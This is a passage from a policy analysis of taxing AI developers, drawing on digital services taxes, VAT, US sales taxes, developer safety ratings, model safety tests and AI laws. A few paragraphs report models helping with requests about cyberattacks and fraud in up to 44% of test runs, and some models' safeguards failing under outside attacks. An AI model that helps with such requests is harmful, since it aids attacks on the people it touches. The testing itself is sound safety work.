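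With a tax on compute, the same process could make things worse. Taxed developers would look for ways to get the same results from fewer chips, and their methods would spread through published models and researchers who change jobs. Untaxed developers would use the chips these methods freed up to do more work. If they had 1,000 units of compute and copied a method that saved 2%, they could do about 20 units more work, in addition to any the tax had already shifted to them. The OpenRouter discounts suggest that they would find buyers, since use rose at least in proportion to the fall in price. A tax on revenue wouldn't add this incentive to save chips.

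The true counterpart of a cleaner furnace is a cheaper way to make a model safe. A tax with lower rates for developers that meet safety benchmarks, as Faivre and Cen suggest, would reward taxed firms for finding one. In the earlier example with 25% leakage, the tax reduced total risk by 50 units, and the untaxed developers' 350 trillion tokens carried 1,050 units. If those developers copied a safeguard that lowered their risk by 5%, total risk would fall by about another 50 units. Foreign steelmakers copy an efficient furnace because it lowers their fuel bill, but a safeguard doesn't lower a developer's bills. A developer that cares little about safety therefore has less reason to copy it, unless its customers or its government insist.

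## Evidence from digital services taxes and value-added tax

Governments have taxed digital services by the customer's location for years. Digital services taxes apply to the revenue of a few very large platforms, such as Google and Amazon, while value-added tax (VAT) applies to most of what consumers buy. Under either tax, a company that moves its servers from France to Texas still owes tax on its French customers.

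### How a digital services tax works

A country can usually tax a foreign company's profits only if the company has an office or some other physical presence there. A search engine can earn a lot of money from a country's users without one. Since 2019, several European governments have responded by taxing revenue instead of profit.

To calculate its digital services tax, France multiplies a company's revenue from the covered services by the French share of their use, then charges 3% of the result (Tax Foundation, 2026). An advertisement counts as French if it appears on a device in France. If a platform earns €10 billion from advertising and French devices account for 5% of it, the company owes 3% of €500 million, or €15 million. The tax does not depend on where the platform's servers, staff or advertisers are.

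| | France | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | 3% | 2% |
| Services covered | Online advertising, sales of user data, marketplaces | Search engines, social media, marketplaces |
| Minimum worldwide revenue from these services | €750 million | £500 million |
| Minimum domestic revenue from these services | €25 million | £25 million |

By 2024, France's digital services tax was raising about €750 million a year and Britain's about £800 million. *Taxing Cross-Border Services*, an International Monetary Fund working paper by Hebous, Crowley and colleagues (2026), reports that these taxes bring in less than 0.1% of total tax revenue in most countries that have them. In Britain, 18 corporate groups paid the tax in its first year, and five of them paid about 90% of the total.

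Neither country's tax covers the sale of access to AI models, though advertising inside a chatbot might count. An AI tax with France's thresholds would exempt new entrants. A large developer with €30 million in French revenue would owe €900,000, while one with €20 million would owe nothing.

### Who ends up paying

Eight days after France's tax became law, Amazon told sellers on its French site that it would raise their fees. Tax Notes' *Amazon Hikes Seller Fees in Wake of French Digital Tax* (2019) quotes the company's notice, which cited the "additional cost" of the tax. When Britain's tax took effect, Amazon and Google each added 2% to their charges there and Apple adjusted its App Store commissions, according to the advocacy group Americans for Tax Reform. Meta absorbed the taxes for years, but Michel's *The Washington Anti-DST Consensus* reports that the company planned to start charging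 advertisers "location fees" in several European countries in July 2026.

Google publishes its surcharges, which mostly follow the tax rates.

| Country | Tax rate | Google's surcharge on advertising |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | 5% | 5% |
| Spain | 3% | 3% |
| Italy | 3% | 2.5% |
| France | 3% | 2% |
| Britain | 2% | 2% |

A surcharge on an invoice doesn't prove that the customer bears the tax. Google sells much of its advertising by auction, so an advertiser willing to pay £100 in total can bid £98 to leave room for the surcharge. Google's revenue would then fall by about the amount of the tax, even though the invoice shows the advertiser paying it.

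Prices are better evidence. Langenmayr and Muddasani (2026), in *Navigating the Amazon*, found that in most countries Amazon raised the fees it charges other retailers for using its platform by about the amount of the digital services tax, and the retailers passed most of the increase on to shoppers. The 2025 draft of the study compares Amazon's fees for storing, packing and delivering goods in France, Italy, Spain and Britain with those in Germany, which had no such tax, from December 2017 to February 2022. Fees rose by at least the full tax in France, Spain and Britain, and only slightly in Italy.

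The draft measures the effect on shoppers by comparing the prices of identical products sold by Amazon and by independent retailers. The tax applies to the fees that the retailers pay Amazon, but not to Amazon's own sales. After the tax began, the independent retailers' prices rose by 0.8% to 2.6% relative to Amazon's. Full pass-through would produce an increase at the low end of that range. If a retailer pays Amazon 27% of its sales in fees, a 3% tax on the fees comes to 0.8% of the price.

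The higher figures mean that shoppers paid more than the tax raised. The draft puts the ratio of shoppers' extra payments to tax revenue at 1.1 to 2.7 outside Italy, and Michel, citing the newer version, gives 1.50 to 2.50 for every euro or pound collected. Retailers may have rounded their prices up. French and Spanish law fixes the prices of new books, and the draft finds no increase for books in either country. This supports the view that the tax caused the other increases, since another source of higher costs for independent retailers would probably have affected unregulated products before the tax too.

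VATupdate (2025) reports a French court ruling that Amazon's storage and delivery service falls outside the tax. If so, Amazon was raising fees on an untaxed service to recover a tax it owed on other fees, and the study's comparison of the French fee increase with the tax rate is weaker evidence about pass-through.

The tax also gives Amazon an advantage over the independent retailers on its site, because it applies to the fees they pay Amazon but not to Amazon's own sales. A tax on token sales could similarly favor AI developers over companies that build on their models. A startup that builds a coding tool on Claude would pay the tax in its token bill, while Anthropic's own coding tool might escape it unless the law also taxed subscriptions.

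### Why AI companies might absorb less of a tax than Google could

Theory suggests that a revenue tax affects prices mainly through the cost of serving each customer. Suppose a company sells *q* units at price *p*, each unit costs *c* to supply, and the government takes a share *t* of revenue. Its profit is

$$\big((1-t)p - c\big)\,q = (1-t)\left(p - \frac{c}{1-t}\right)q$$

The company therefore sets its price as if it paid no tax and each unit cost *c*/(1 − *t*). When *c* is close to zero, as it is for showing one more advertisement, the tax barely changes the most profitable price and the company bears nearly all of it. Hebous and colleagues cite a model of platforms with this result, but warn that it may not hold when platforms compete.

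Inference costs money because every token uses chips and electricity. Suppose a developer with no close rival charges $40 per million tokens that cost it $10 to supply. Under a 3% revenue tax, it sets its price as if the cost were $10.31. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, its most profitable price goes up by about 15 cents, and customers bear about an eighth of the tax. If the price elasticity of demand stays constant instead, its most profitable price is $41.24, and customers bear the whole tax.

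A company that hosts an open-weight model for a thin profit is less able to absorb a tax, because even a 3% tax could wipe out its profit. So a tax on every seller would probably raise the price of Kimi by at least as large a percentage as the price of Fable 5.2. If the tax covered only the leading American developers, they could absorb it from their margins to keep customers, which would reduce their budgets somewhat.

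### Whether anything moved

The studies of digital services taxes measure prices and trade. They don't track staff, research laboratories or servers, so they can't show that firms didn't move. The argument that firms stay is based on the design of the tax, since moving doesn't lower a company's tax if it keeps its customers. Michel, an economist at the Cato Institute, predicts in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas* (2026) that heavy taxes on chips, power and data centers would shift AI development offshore. Michel objects to digital services taxes for a different reason, which is that customers end up paying them.

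Customers may buy less, though. Hebous and colleagues compared imports of digital and other services from 2005 to 2023 in countries that adopted a digital services tax and countries that didn't. After adoption, digital imports fell by a statistically significant amount relative to other imports. But the study's digital category covers telecommunications, computer and information services, and excludes advertising, which trade statistics put under other business services. Much of what the study counts was therefore never subject to the tax. The drop might reflect something else that changed in the same countries, and Hebous and colleagues call the evidence suggestive.

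A company could also avoid a destination-based tax by misstating where its customers are. That is hard when the tax depends on the location of the user's device, as France's does for advertising. It would be easier under an AI tax based on the billing address, because a multinational could buy all its tokens through an affiliate in an untaxed country and let staff everywhere use them.

### American retaliation

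Most of the companies that owe digital services taxes are American, and successive US governments have treated the taxes as discrimination. Their main tool is Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs in response to foreign practices that an investigation finds unfair. The first investigation, in 2019, was into France's tax. In June 2020, the US trade representative began investigating taxes that ten trading partners had adopted or were considering (Fortnam 2020, *USTR announces new investigations into digital services taxes*).

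The United States announced 25% tariffs on some French goods in July 2020 but kept postponing them. In October 2021 it dropped its tariff threats against Austria, Britain, France, Italy and Spain. In return, the five countries agreed to credit companies' digital tax payments against what they would owe under a planned global agreement on taxing multinationals. That agreement has stalled, and the digital taxes, which were meant to be temporary, remain in place.

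*US initiates review of other countries' imposition of Digital Services Taxes* (VATupdate, 2025) reports that President Trump returned to the issue in February 2025, when he ordered a review of the taxes in seven countries. Canada, one of the seven, had passed a 3% tax in June 2024 that covered revenue back to the start of 2022, so the first bills were large. On June 27, 2025, three days before the bills were due, Trump broke off trade talks with Canada. Two days later, Canada announced that it would withdraw the tax, and the talks resumed.

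India also gave up its taxes while it was trying to improve trade relations with Washington. It abolished a 2% levy on foreign online sellers in August 2024 and a 6% levy on digital advertising in April 2025. Indian advertisers withheld the advertising levy from their payments to foreign platforms, so India didn't need the platforms' cooperation to collect it. A country could tax tokens bought from a Chinese developer in the same way, at least when the buyer is a business.

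The threats grew in 2026. In April, Trump threatened Britain with a "big tariff", according to Lacey's *The UK tax that makes President Trump furious* (2026). In June he threatened a 100% tariff on French wine and champagne, and then one on all goods from any country that imposed a digital services tax on American companies. Xinhua's *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax* (2026) quotes him as saying the tariff would override trade deals.

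It isn't clear which law would allow him to impose such a tariff immediately. In February, the Supreme Court struck down his broad emergency-powers tariffs, and the 10% global tariff he ordered in their place could last only 150 days. Section 301 remains available but takes longer. In April, the trade representative said that some actions against digital trade barriers were "in draft" (Hubacker, 2026, *Digital services taxes target of draft Section 301 actions, USTR says*). The Section 301 findings against 14 economies that USTR (2026) announced in November concerned excess factory capacity.

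Despite the threats, the European Union is considering a tax of its own. On November 21, European Council President António Costa proposed a 3% tax on companies with more than €750 million in worldwide revenue and more than €50 million in digital revenue in the EU. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Tech lobby CCIA urges EU leaders to reject a 3% digital services*, the European Commission expects the tax to raise €5.9 billion a year, which implies about €197 billion in taxable revenue. This would be added to national taxes, so a platform could owe 6% on advertising in France.

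The proposed EU digital levy may not pass. Euronews (2026) reported that in September most EU governments opposed or doubted a group of possible new taxes that included a digital one. A budget summit in late November ended without a deal, and EconoTimes' *EU Budget Talks Revive Proposed 3% Digital Levy for 2028-2034* says negotiators hope to discuss the legislation in 2027. EU tax laws generally need the agreement of all 27 governments, so a single country worried about tariffs could block the levy.

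### Who can keep such a tax

A country's exposure to American trade explains whether it keeps a digital services tax better than its size or its alliance with the United States does. Canada is a close ally and India is one of the world's largest economies, but both dropped their taxes under American pressure. Austria, a much smaller country, still has its tax. Canada sends about three quarters of its goods exports to the United States, while Austria belongs to a bloc that negotiates trade policy together and can respond with its own tariffs.

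A country that takes the threat of American tariffs seriously has little financial reason to impose a digital services tax, because the duties could far exceed the revenue. If a country raises $1 billion a year from its tax and sells $60 billion of goods to the United States, a 10% American tariff would put $6 billion of duties on those goods, though American buyers would bear part of it. The European taxes have survived partly because the United States has so far backed down or settled. Some countries have now promised in trade agreements with the United States not to impose digital taxes that discriminate against American companies.

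A foreign tax on AI revenue would probably start the same dispute as digital services taxes, since American developers would owe much of it. A US tax on AI sold to American customers wouldn't, because Washington would be taxing mostly its own companies. Retaliation is therefore a smaller problem for Casar's or Amodei's proposal than for a European version of it.

Trump has also said that digital taxes and regulations "give a complete pass to China's largest Tech Companies", according to ITIF (2026). This resembles the fear that taxing AI would shift development to less careful developers. The French and British laws don't exempt anyone by nationality, so a Chinese platform with enough users in those countries owes the tax too. But a government can choose services and thresholds that spare particular companies. Americans for Tax Reform says Turkish legislators openly stated that their tax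 would not affect domestic companies.

### Luxembourg's lost advantage

VAT is a cleaner test of what happens when a tax moves from the seller's location to the customer's. Until 2015, companies based in the EU that sold digital services to consumers charged their own country's VAT rate, while companies based outside the EU had to charge the rate of the customer's country. American companies therefore had a reason to sell to Europeans through a subsidiary in Luxembourg, which had the EU's lowest standard rate, 15%, and from 2012 charged only 3% on e-books. Amazon and Apple's iTunes store both sold through Luxembourg.

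In 2014, a British reader buying an e-book priced at £5 before tax paid £5.15 to a seller in Luxembourg and £6 to one in Britain, where the rate was 20%. On January 1, 2015, the EU began charging VAT on telecommunications, broadcasting and electronic services at the rate of the customer's country. The same e-book then cost £6 from either seller.

Luxembourg lost the revenue gradually. Under a transitional rule, it kept 30% of the VAT that its sellers owed to other EU countries in 2015 and 2016, 15% in 2017 and 2018, and nothing after that. It also raised its standard rate to 17% on the day of the change to make up some of the loss.

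Amazon still has its European headquarters in Luxembourg, but Apple moved its iTunes business from there to Ireland in 2017. It is hard to know how much the VAT change influenced either decision, because rules on corporate profits were changing at the same time and both countries were attractive places to book profits. In May 2015, for instance, Amazon began recording its retail sales in Germany and Britain through local branches, which affected its corporate tax.

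Before 2015, an origin-based tax pulled an industry's sales into Luxembourg, a country of about half a million people. But the gap in rates was very large, up to 24 percentage points for e-books (3% in Luxembourg and 27% in Hungary). Sellers also moved their legal addresses much more than their product development. Amazon, for example, could sell e-books from Luxembourg without designing the Kindle there.

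### How VAT reaches foreign sellers

The 2015 change would have required a small software company to register for VAT in every EU country where it had customers. The EU avoided this with an online system called the Mini One Stop Shop. A seller registers in one country, files one quarterly return and makes one payment, which the tax authorities divide among the customers' countries. Sellers outside the EU can use it too. Hebous and colleagues report that more than 60 countries now require foreign sellers of digital services or low-value goods to register and collect VAT, and many offer a simplified procedure.

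Some countries require online platforms, rather than sellers, to collect VAT. If a consumer buys a subscription to a Chinese chatbot through Apple's App Store, a country can require Apple to add the VAT. This does not cover payments made directly to an unregistered foreign developer.

When a business buys a service from abroad, it reports the VAT itself under a method called the reverse charge, so collection doesn't depend on the seller. A French manufacturer that buys €1 million of tokens from Moonshot reports €200,000 of VAT and normally deducts the same amount as a business cost, so it owes no VAT on the purchase. Korinek and Lockwood recommend this exemption for business inputs, and Irwin and colleagues also want it for a token tax.

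Banks, hospitals and schools often can't deduct VAT because their own services are exempt. At a 20% rate, a bank that buys €1 million of tokens bears the full €200,000 of VAT. If a foreign supplier escaped the tax, it would have a 20% price advantage over a domestic one. The reverse charge removes this advantage by making the bank report and pay the VAT itself. This doesn't require the Chinese government's cooperation, but it does require the bank to report honestly.

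VAT also covers some of the AI use that a narrower tax on tokens would miss. A consumer who rents a server or buys a computer to run an open-weight model pays VAT on the rent or the purchase. If they already own the computer, the only additional tax is the VAT on the electricity.

European consumers already pay tax on AI at a much higher rate than the American proposals would charge at first. A French chatbot subscriber pays 20% VAT, more than six times Amodei's 3%. The rate is the same on foreign and domestic services, so the subscriber has little tax reason to switch suppliers. Hebous and colleagues estimate that fully effective VAT on all digital services could raise at most 12% of total tax revenue in rich countries. Much of that would come from domestic services.

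### American taxes that already cover cloud services

The United States has no VAT, but many states and some cities tax software that customers use over the internet. The tax categories predate today's AI, and states differ on whether they cover paid chatbots or AI use billed by the token.

| Place | What the tax covers | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago | Use of a provider's computers or software by customers in the city | 15% |
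| New York City | Ready-made software, including remote access | 8.875%, state and local combined |
| Pennsylvania | Ready-made software, including remote access | 6%, plus local tax in some places |
| Texas | Data processing, including much hosted software | 6.25% on 80% of the price, or 5%, plus local tax |
| Maryland | Many software and IT services sold to businesses | 3% |
| California | Not generally applied to software used remotely | None |

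Unlike VAT, US sales taxes on software generally give business customers no deduction. A Manhattan law firm pays the full 8.875% on its software and may pass some of it on to clients in higher fees. The economic objection to taxing business inputs therefore already applies to much of the software sold in the US.

American sales taxes show how location rules affect companies. Before 2018, a state could make a seller collect its sales tax only if the seller had a physical presence there, so online retailers had a reason to keep warehouses out of populous states. Amazon did so for years. In 2018, the Supreme Court ruled in *South Dakota v. Wayfair* that states could require collection from any seller with enough customers in the state, even one with no buildings there. Agrawal and Fox, cited by Hebous and colleagues, found that the immediate gain in revenue was modest, probably because many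 large online sellers were already collecting the tax.

When a seller doesn't collect sales tax, the customer usually owes an equivalent "use tax". Businesses, which face audits, often pay it, but consumers rarely do. If a federal AI tax relied on buyers to pay it, a bank that bought tokens from an unregistered foreign developer would probably pay more often than a student who did the same.

Chicago's tax is the closest existing equivalent to a heavy local tax on cloud computing. In 2015 the city extended an old tax on leased equipment to online services. The rate was 9% in 2024, 11% in 2025 and 15% from January 2026. The tax applies where the customer uses the service, so a provider can't reduce it by moving its data center out of Illinois. A customer with staff elsewhere can pay tax on only the Chicago share of its bill. At the 2026 rate, a company that spends $1 million a year and has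 60% of its users in Chicago owes $90,000.

The customer can still avoid the tax by moving the users. If a company has 1,000 staff, 600 of them in Chicago, reassigning 100 of the 600 to a suburban office would save it $15,000 a year, less than the office's rent. It could save the same amount by claiming that those 100 people mostly work from home outside the city. The city would receive a smaller payment either way and would need an audit to find out which had happened.

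## How much safety differs between developers, and whether cost pressure lowers it

A tax that shifts customers between developers makes AI more dangerous only if the developers gaining customers are less careful than those losing them. The earlier calculations assumed, for illustration, that untaxed developers were three times as risky as taxed ones. Several organizations that now grade developers or test their models find large differences, many of them between companies in the same country.

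### Ratings of the companies

The broadest comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. The institute collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3 from public documents, test results and a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, such as testing for dangerous abilities. A company's overall score is the average of its six grades, on a scale from 0 (F) to 4 (A).

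| Developer | Home | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | US | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | US and Britain | 2.01 | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | US | 1.32 | D+ | C- | D- |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | China | 0.88 | F | D- | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | F | D- | C- |
| xAI | US | 0.65 | D- | D | F |
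| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | F | F |

The five American companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese ones 0.74, a gap about half as large as the one between Anthropic and xAI. Z.ai scores slightly higher than xAI, so a customer who leaves Anthropic for xAI moves further down the scale than one who leaves for Z.ai. Rankings also change quickly. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Meta rose from sixth in the previous edition to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

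The scores depend heavily on what companies publish, and the institute acknowledges that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice. Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer its survey and have the four lowest scores. Careless companies may be less willing to answer, or not answering may itself have lowered the scores.

The "current harms" grades depend less on disclosure, because they draw on safety benchmarks and incident records. Converted to numbers, they average about 1.5 for the American companies and 1.4 for the Chinese ones, so the national gap almost disappears. This may make the Chinese companies look better than they are, since American developers face more lawsuits and press coverage in the countries where most of the graders work.

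Six of the seven graders work in North America or Britain, and one, Yi Zeng, works in Beijing. The institute gave them all a summary of Chinese regulation to reduce bias, but it keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check whether nationality affected the grades. The institute also has a stake in one of its 37 indicators, which records whether a company endorsed a campaign the institute organized in 2025 to prohibit the development of superintelligence.

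Two omissions matter for relocation. The institute couldn't assess what companies spend on protecting their model weights, and the security of those weights is the main safety concern when a developer moves its servers abroad. It also didn't grade Moonshot, the maker of Kimi.

SaferAI, another nonprofit, rates only the safety frameworks that developers publish, which set out the risks they will test for and what they will do if a model crosses a danger threshold. The Future of Life Institute reused SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its own framework grades, so agreement between the two ratings would not be independent confirmation. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published frameworks, and the other four companies have not. A framework doesn't always bind the company that wrote it. OpenAI's leadership can override its safety advisory group, and one grader called xAI's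 thresholds "effectively non-binding". Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that work on responsible AI is growing unevenly and more slowly than the use of AI.

### Tests of the models

Testing a model directly avoids the problem of disclosure. *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes a test of 15 open-weight models by Arena, a company known for ranking models by users' votes. Arena took 735 requests that a model should refuse, involving cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy, from 180,000 real conversations. It gave each model every request five times in an isolated environment, and other models judged whether the model had helped.

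On average, the models helped in about 15% of runs. The rate was 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, 8.4% for the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, and 44.2% for M3.1 Flash, from the Chinese developer MiniMax. The two Chinese models differ from each other much more than Kimi differs from Inkling.

These rates give a rough idea of the relative risk in the break-even condition, which depends heavily on which untaxed developer gains the customers. Suppose a tax covered only Thinking Machines, and the rate of helping with dangerous requests were a fair measure of risk. The break-even leakage rate would be 43% (3.6 divided by 8.4) if the lost customers went to Kimi, but 8% if they went to M3.1 Flash.

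Arena's rates are a crude measure of risk because they don't account for how capable each model is or how rarely ordinary customers make dangerous requests. Arena calls the test a preview and has not yet run it on closed models, so the results can't show how Kimi compares with Fable 5.2.

Closed models differ too, even among American companies. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, reports that the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held up under identical attacks, while those of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did not. Google ranks third for its practices but still sells a model with weak safeguards.

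Comparisons of open and closed models depend on how the tester sets up the models. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that rewards models for refusing harmful requests and for answering similar harmless ones. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, with any filters the developers have added. It runs open-weight models locally without such filters, because a determined wrongdoer would do the same. A company that buys an open-weight model such as Kimi from a careful host might therefore get more protection than the test suggests. This difference in setup may also partly explain why open-weight models did worst as autonomous agents in another comparison, reported in Whitehead's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (2026).

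### The US government's evaluations of Chinese models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, has tested several Chinese models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. Of these, only security bears directly on safety. CAISI warned that security weaknesses could put application developers and consumers at risk, and businesses that build on a model are the customers a tax would be most likely to push to another developer.

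CAISI's later results mostly concern capability. DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed the best American models by about eight months in April 2026, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. In July, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Shen (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the leading American models. The American models were unnamed, so readers can't compare Kimi K3 with a particular rival.

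A model that scores low on hacking is less dangerous, whatever its developer's standards. So some of the evidence critics use to show that Chinese models are inferior weakens the argument that moving customers to them would be dangerous. CAISI is part of a department that promotes American business, which is a reason to want similar tests from other governments.

### What the law requires

Legal duties could limit how far a developer cuts safety when money is short. They differ between places, as the table shows.

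| Place | Status in December 2026 | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report incidents within 15 days |
| New York (RAISE Act) | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois (SB 315) | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |
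| European Union (AI Act, general-purpose models) | Duties since August 2025 | Document models; for the most capable ones, assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents |
| China (generative AI rules) | In force since 2023 | Pass a security assessment and file algorithms before release; keep records of training data |

The American laws mainly require large developers to disclose what they do. New York's covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster describes Illinois's as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. A smaller foreign developer that gained customers because of an American tax could stay below New York's revenue threshold for some time.

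China's rules are stricter in that a company must satisfy regulators before offering a chatbot to the public. The Future of Life Institute lists penalties that include fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover, suspension of the service and removal from app stores. But much of the assessment concerns content the authorities ban, and the rules cover services for the public in China, so they do little to protect an American company that downloads a Chinese model.

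The institute suggests that Chinese companies make few voluntary safety commitments partly because their government sets the rules. Its graders still criticized leaving the most extreme risks entirely to regulators, calling it "complete passivity". On some points, however, a Chinese company reports doing more than an American one. Z.ai told the institute that it has a written policy of notifying regulators if a model exceeds the company's limit for unacceptable risk, while OpenAI said it had no such policy.

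Developers under stricter laws don't have higher safety ratings. Mistral operates under the EU's rules and came last. Google DeepMind, which came third, has its headquarters in London, and Britain had no binding law on the development of the most advanced models when *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) reviewed the country's approach. Anthropic and xAI both fall under California's law, but their ratings are two points apart. These laws are new and may take years to change what companies do.

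Abiri argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that clear rules reduce uncertainty and that investment flows toward regulated markets. If so, a government could set a minimum safety standard at little cost to its own developers, and the standard would limit how far they could cut safety in response to a tax. But Abiri's main examples come from other industries, such as car makers under environmental standards, and frontier AI developers have been subject to California's law for less than a year.

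### Open-weight models

A developer that keeps a model's weights private can monitor requests, close accounts and repair a safeguard that fails. Once it publishes them, other people can remove the safeguards and run the model privately, and the developer can't recall it, as AISI notes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). AISI also lists benefits of publishing weights, such as private hosting and independent safety research. American companies publish weights too. Before releasing its gpt-oss models, OpenAI retrained them on biology and cybersecurity tasks to estimate how dangerous malicious users could make them.

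Since safeguards can be removed, the most durable precaution is to limit what a model learns. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, removing cyber-related data from its training material while keeping general coding skills, according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). The company said it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is evidence against the view that Chinese developers are uniformly careless, although China had proposed export controls on AI hacking tools the week before, so regulation may have been part of the motive.

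The Next Web reported that the precaution lowered the model's score on a hacking test only from 90.5% to 81%, still far above the previous version's 33%. AISI then found that on three new simulated networks, Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which was released in June. No open-weight model had reached that level before. Moonshot kept to its stated aim because closed models reached that level first, but their lead was only a few months. In July, AISI estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months in hacking ability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

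Weights that anyone can download also weaken part of the argument against AI taxes, because a criminal who wants a model without safeguards can get one with or without a tax. The customers a 3% tax would push toward Kimi are mostly ordinary businesses doing harmless work. Apart from helping to fund Moonshot's next model, they add danger mainly if they give an easily manipulated agent access to their own systems.

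### What developers disclose about safety spending

A tax could also make the taxed developers less careful by shrinking their budgets. Outsiders would struggle to notice, because developers disclose very little about what they spend on safety. When the Future of Life Institute asked developers how many technical staff worked mainly on safety research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams or research areas but gave no numbers. Z.ai reported a safety center with more than ten people, who work on immediate product safety.

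Figures on the money and computing power that developers devote to safety are just as scarce. The OpenAI Foundation has promised to invest at least $1 billion over twelve months, with protecting society from AI risks as a core focus, but the sum also covers other causes and isn't the company's own safety budget. In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superintelligent AI. It disbanded the team in 2024, and Fortune reported that the team had never received close to that share.

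### What a tax would do to a developer's budget

A 3% tax on Anthropic's revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 would be about $510 million. Anthropic's operating loss for the quarter was $567 million, according to Fortune. The tax would increase that loss to about $1.08 billion if Anthropic passed none of it on to customers, or to about $820 million if it passed on half.

The same tax is smaller relative to Anthropic's costs, which were about $17.6 billion in the quarter. Cutting every budget by 2.9% would cover it, and a safety team of 300 people would lose about nine. But a company can't cut every budget equally, because contracts fix much of what it pays for computing. If Anthropic took the money mostly from staff and research, safety teams would lose far more.

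Less profitable companies don't obviously score lower in the safety ratings. OpenAI and Anthropic, which have been losing money, rank above Google and Meta, which earn large profits from advertising. This is weak evidence, because the ratings cover only nine companies and their founders differ in how much they worry about AI. Comparing companies also doesn't show what one company would do if its own finances got worse.

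### Evidence from airlines, factories and reactors

Evidence from other industries suggests that financial pressure can lower safety. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) found that among 35 American airlines from 1957 to 1986, lower profits were followed by higher accident rates, particularly at smaller airlines. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) found that American companies had more workplace injuries when they carried more debt or lost cash flow, and fewer when cash unexpectedly came in. The drop in injuries when unexpected cash came in makes it less likely that bad management explains both the money problems and the injuries.

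Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, found that safety did not deteriorate when about half of America's commercial reactors passed from price-regulated utilities to independent companies, which had more reason to cut costs. By some measures it improved. One likely reason is that a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down after a fault, so the owner profits from good maintenance. Inspectors also watch reactors closely.

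Some AI safety work, like maintenance at a reactor, protects the developer's own sales. A bank, for example, won't keep buying a model that leaks its customers' data. Work to stop a model from helping someone build a biological weapon mostly protects people who aren't the developer's customers, and the United States doesn't require an inspector to approve a model before release. A developer short of money would be more tempted to cut this work than the work that protects its sales. The pressure would probably be greatest at young developers without another business to support them, as it was for the cash-poor companies in the Korean and Californian studies.

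A little neglect of safety could cancel the benefit of a small tax. Suppose a 3% tax cuts the taxed developers' sales from 1,000 trillion tokens a month to 980 trillion and, as in the earlier example, 25% of the lost sales go to rivals three times as risky. The tax then removes 20 units of risk and adds 15. A rise of about 0.5% in the taxed developers' risk per token would cancel the 5-unit gain. Even with no leakage, a rise of about 2% would cancel the benefit.

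### Pressure from rivals

The risk of losing customers by releasing late already gives developers a stronger reason to hurry their safety work than a 3% tax would. An equation that Zhang and colleagues estimated from OpenRouter data implies that a developer loses as many customers by releasing a model two weeks late as by raising its price 6% to 17%. Two companies told the Future of Life Institute that the longest continuous access they had given an outside evaluator before a release was between two and three weeks. Some of that testing can overlap with other work, so it may delay a release by less time than it takes. OpenAI indicated that outside testing of its model ended only after a period of broad use inside the company.

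Competition has also weakened promises about the most dangerous models. According to the institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all softened or dropped pledges to pause development on their own if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's framework, for example, lets the company adjust its requirements in response to rivals. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of a pause, but only if several well-funded developers, including Chinese ones, stopped at the same time under terms that everyone could verify.

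A tax could reduce safety even if no developer's budget changed. If a tax on American developers helped a less careful rival close the gap, the American companies' own policies would give them grounds to relax their standards. A 3% tax would move too few customers to close much of the gap, but a much heavier tax on the careful developers alone could give them those grounds.

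## How the tax designs compare

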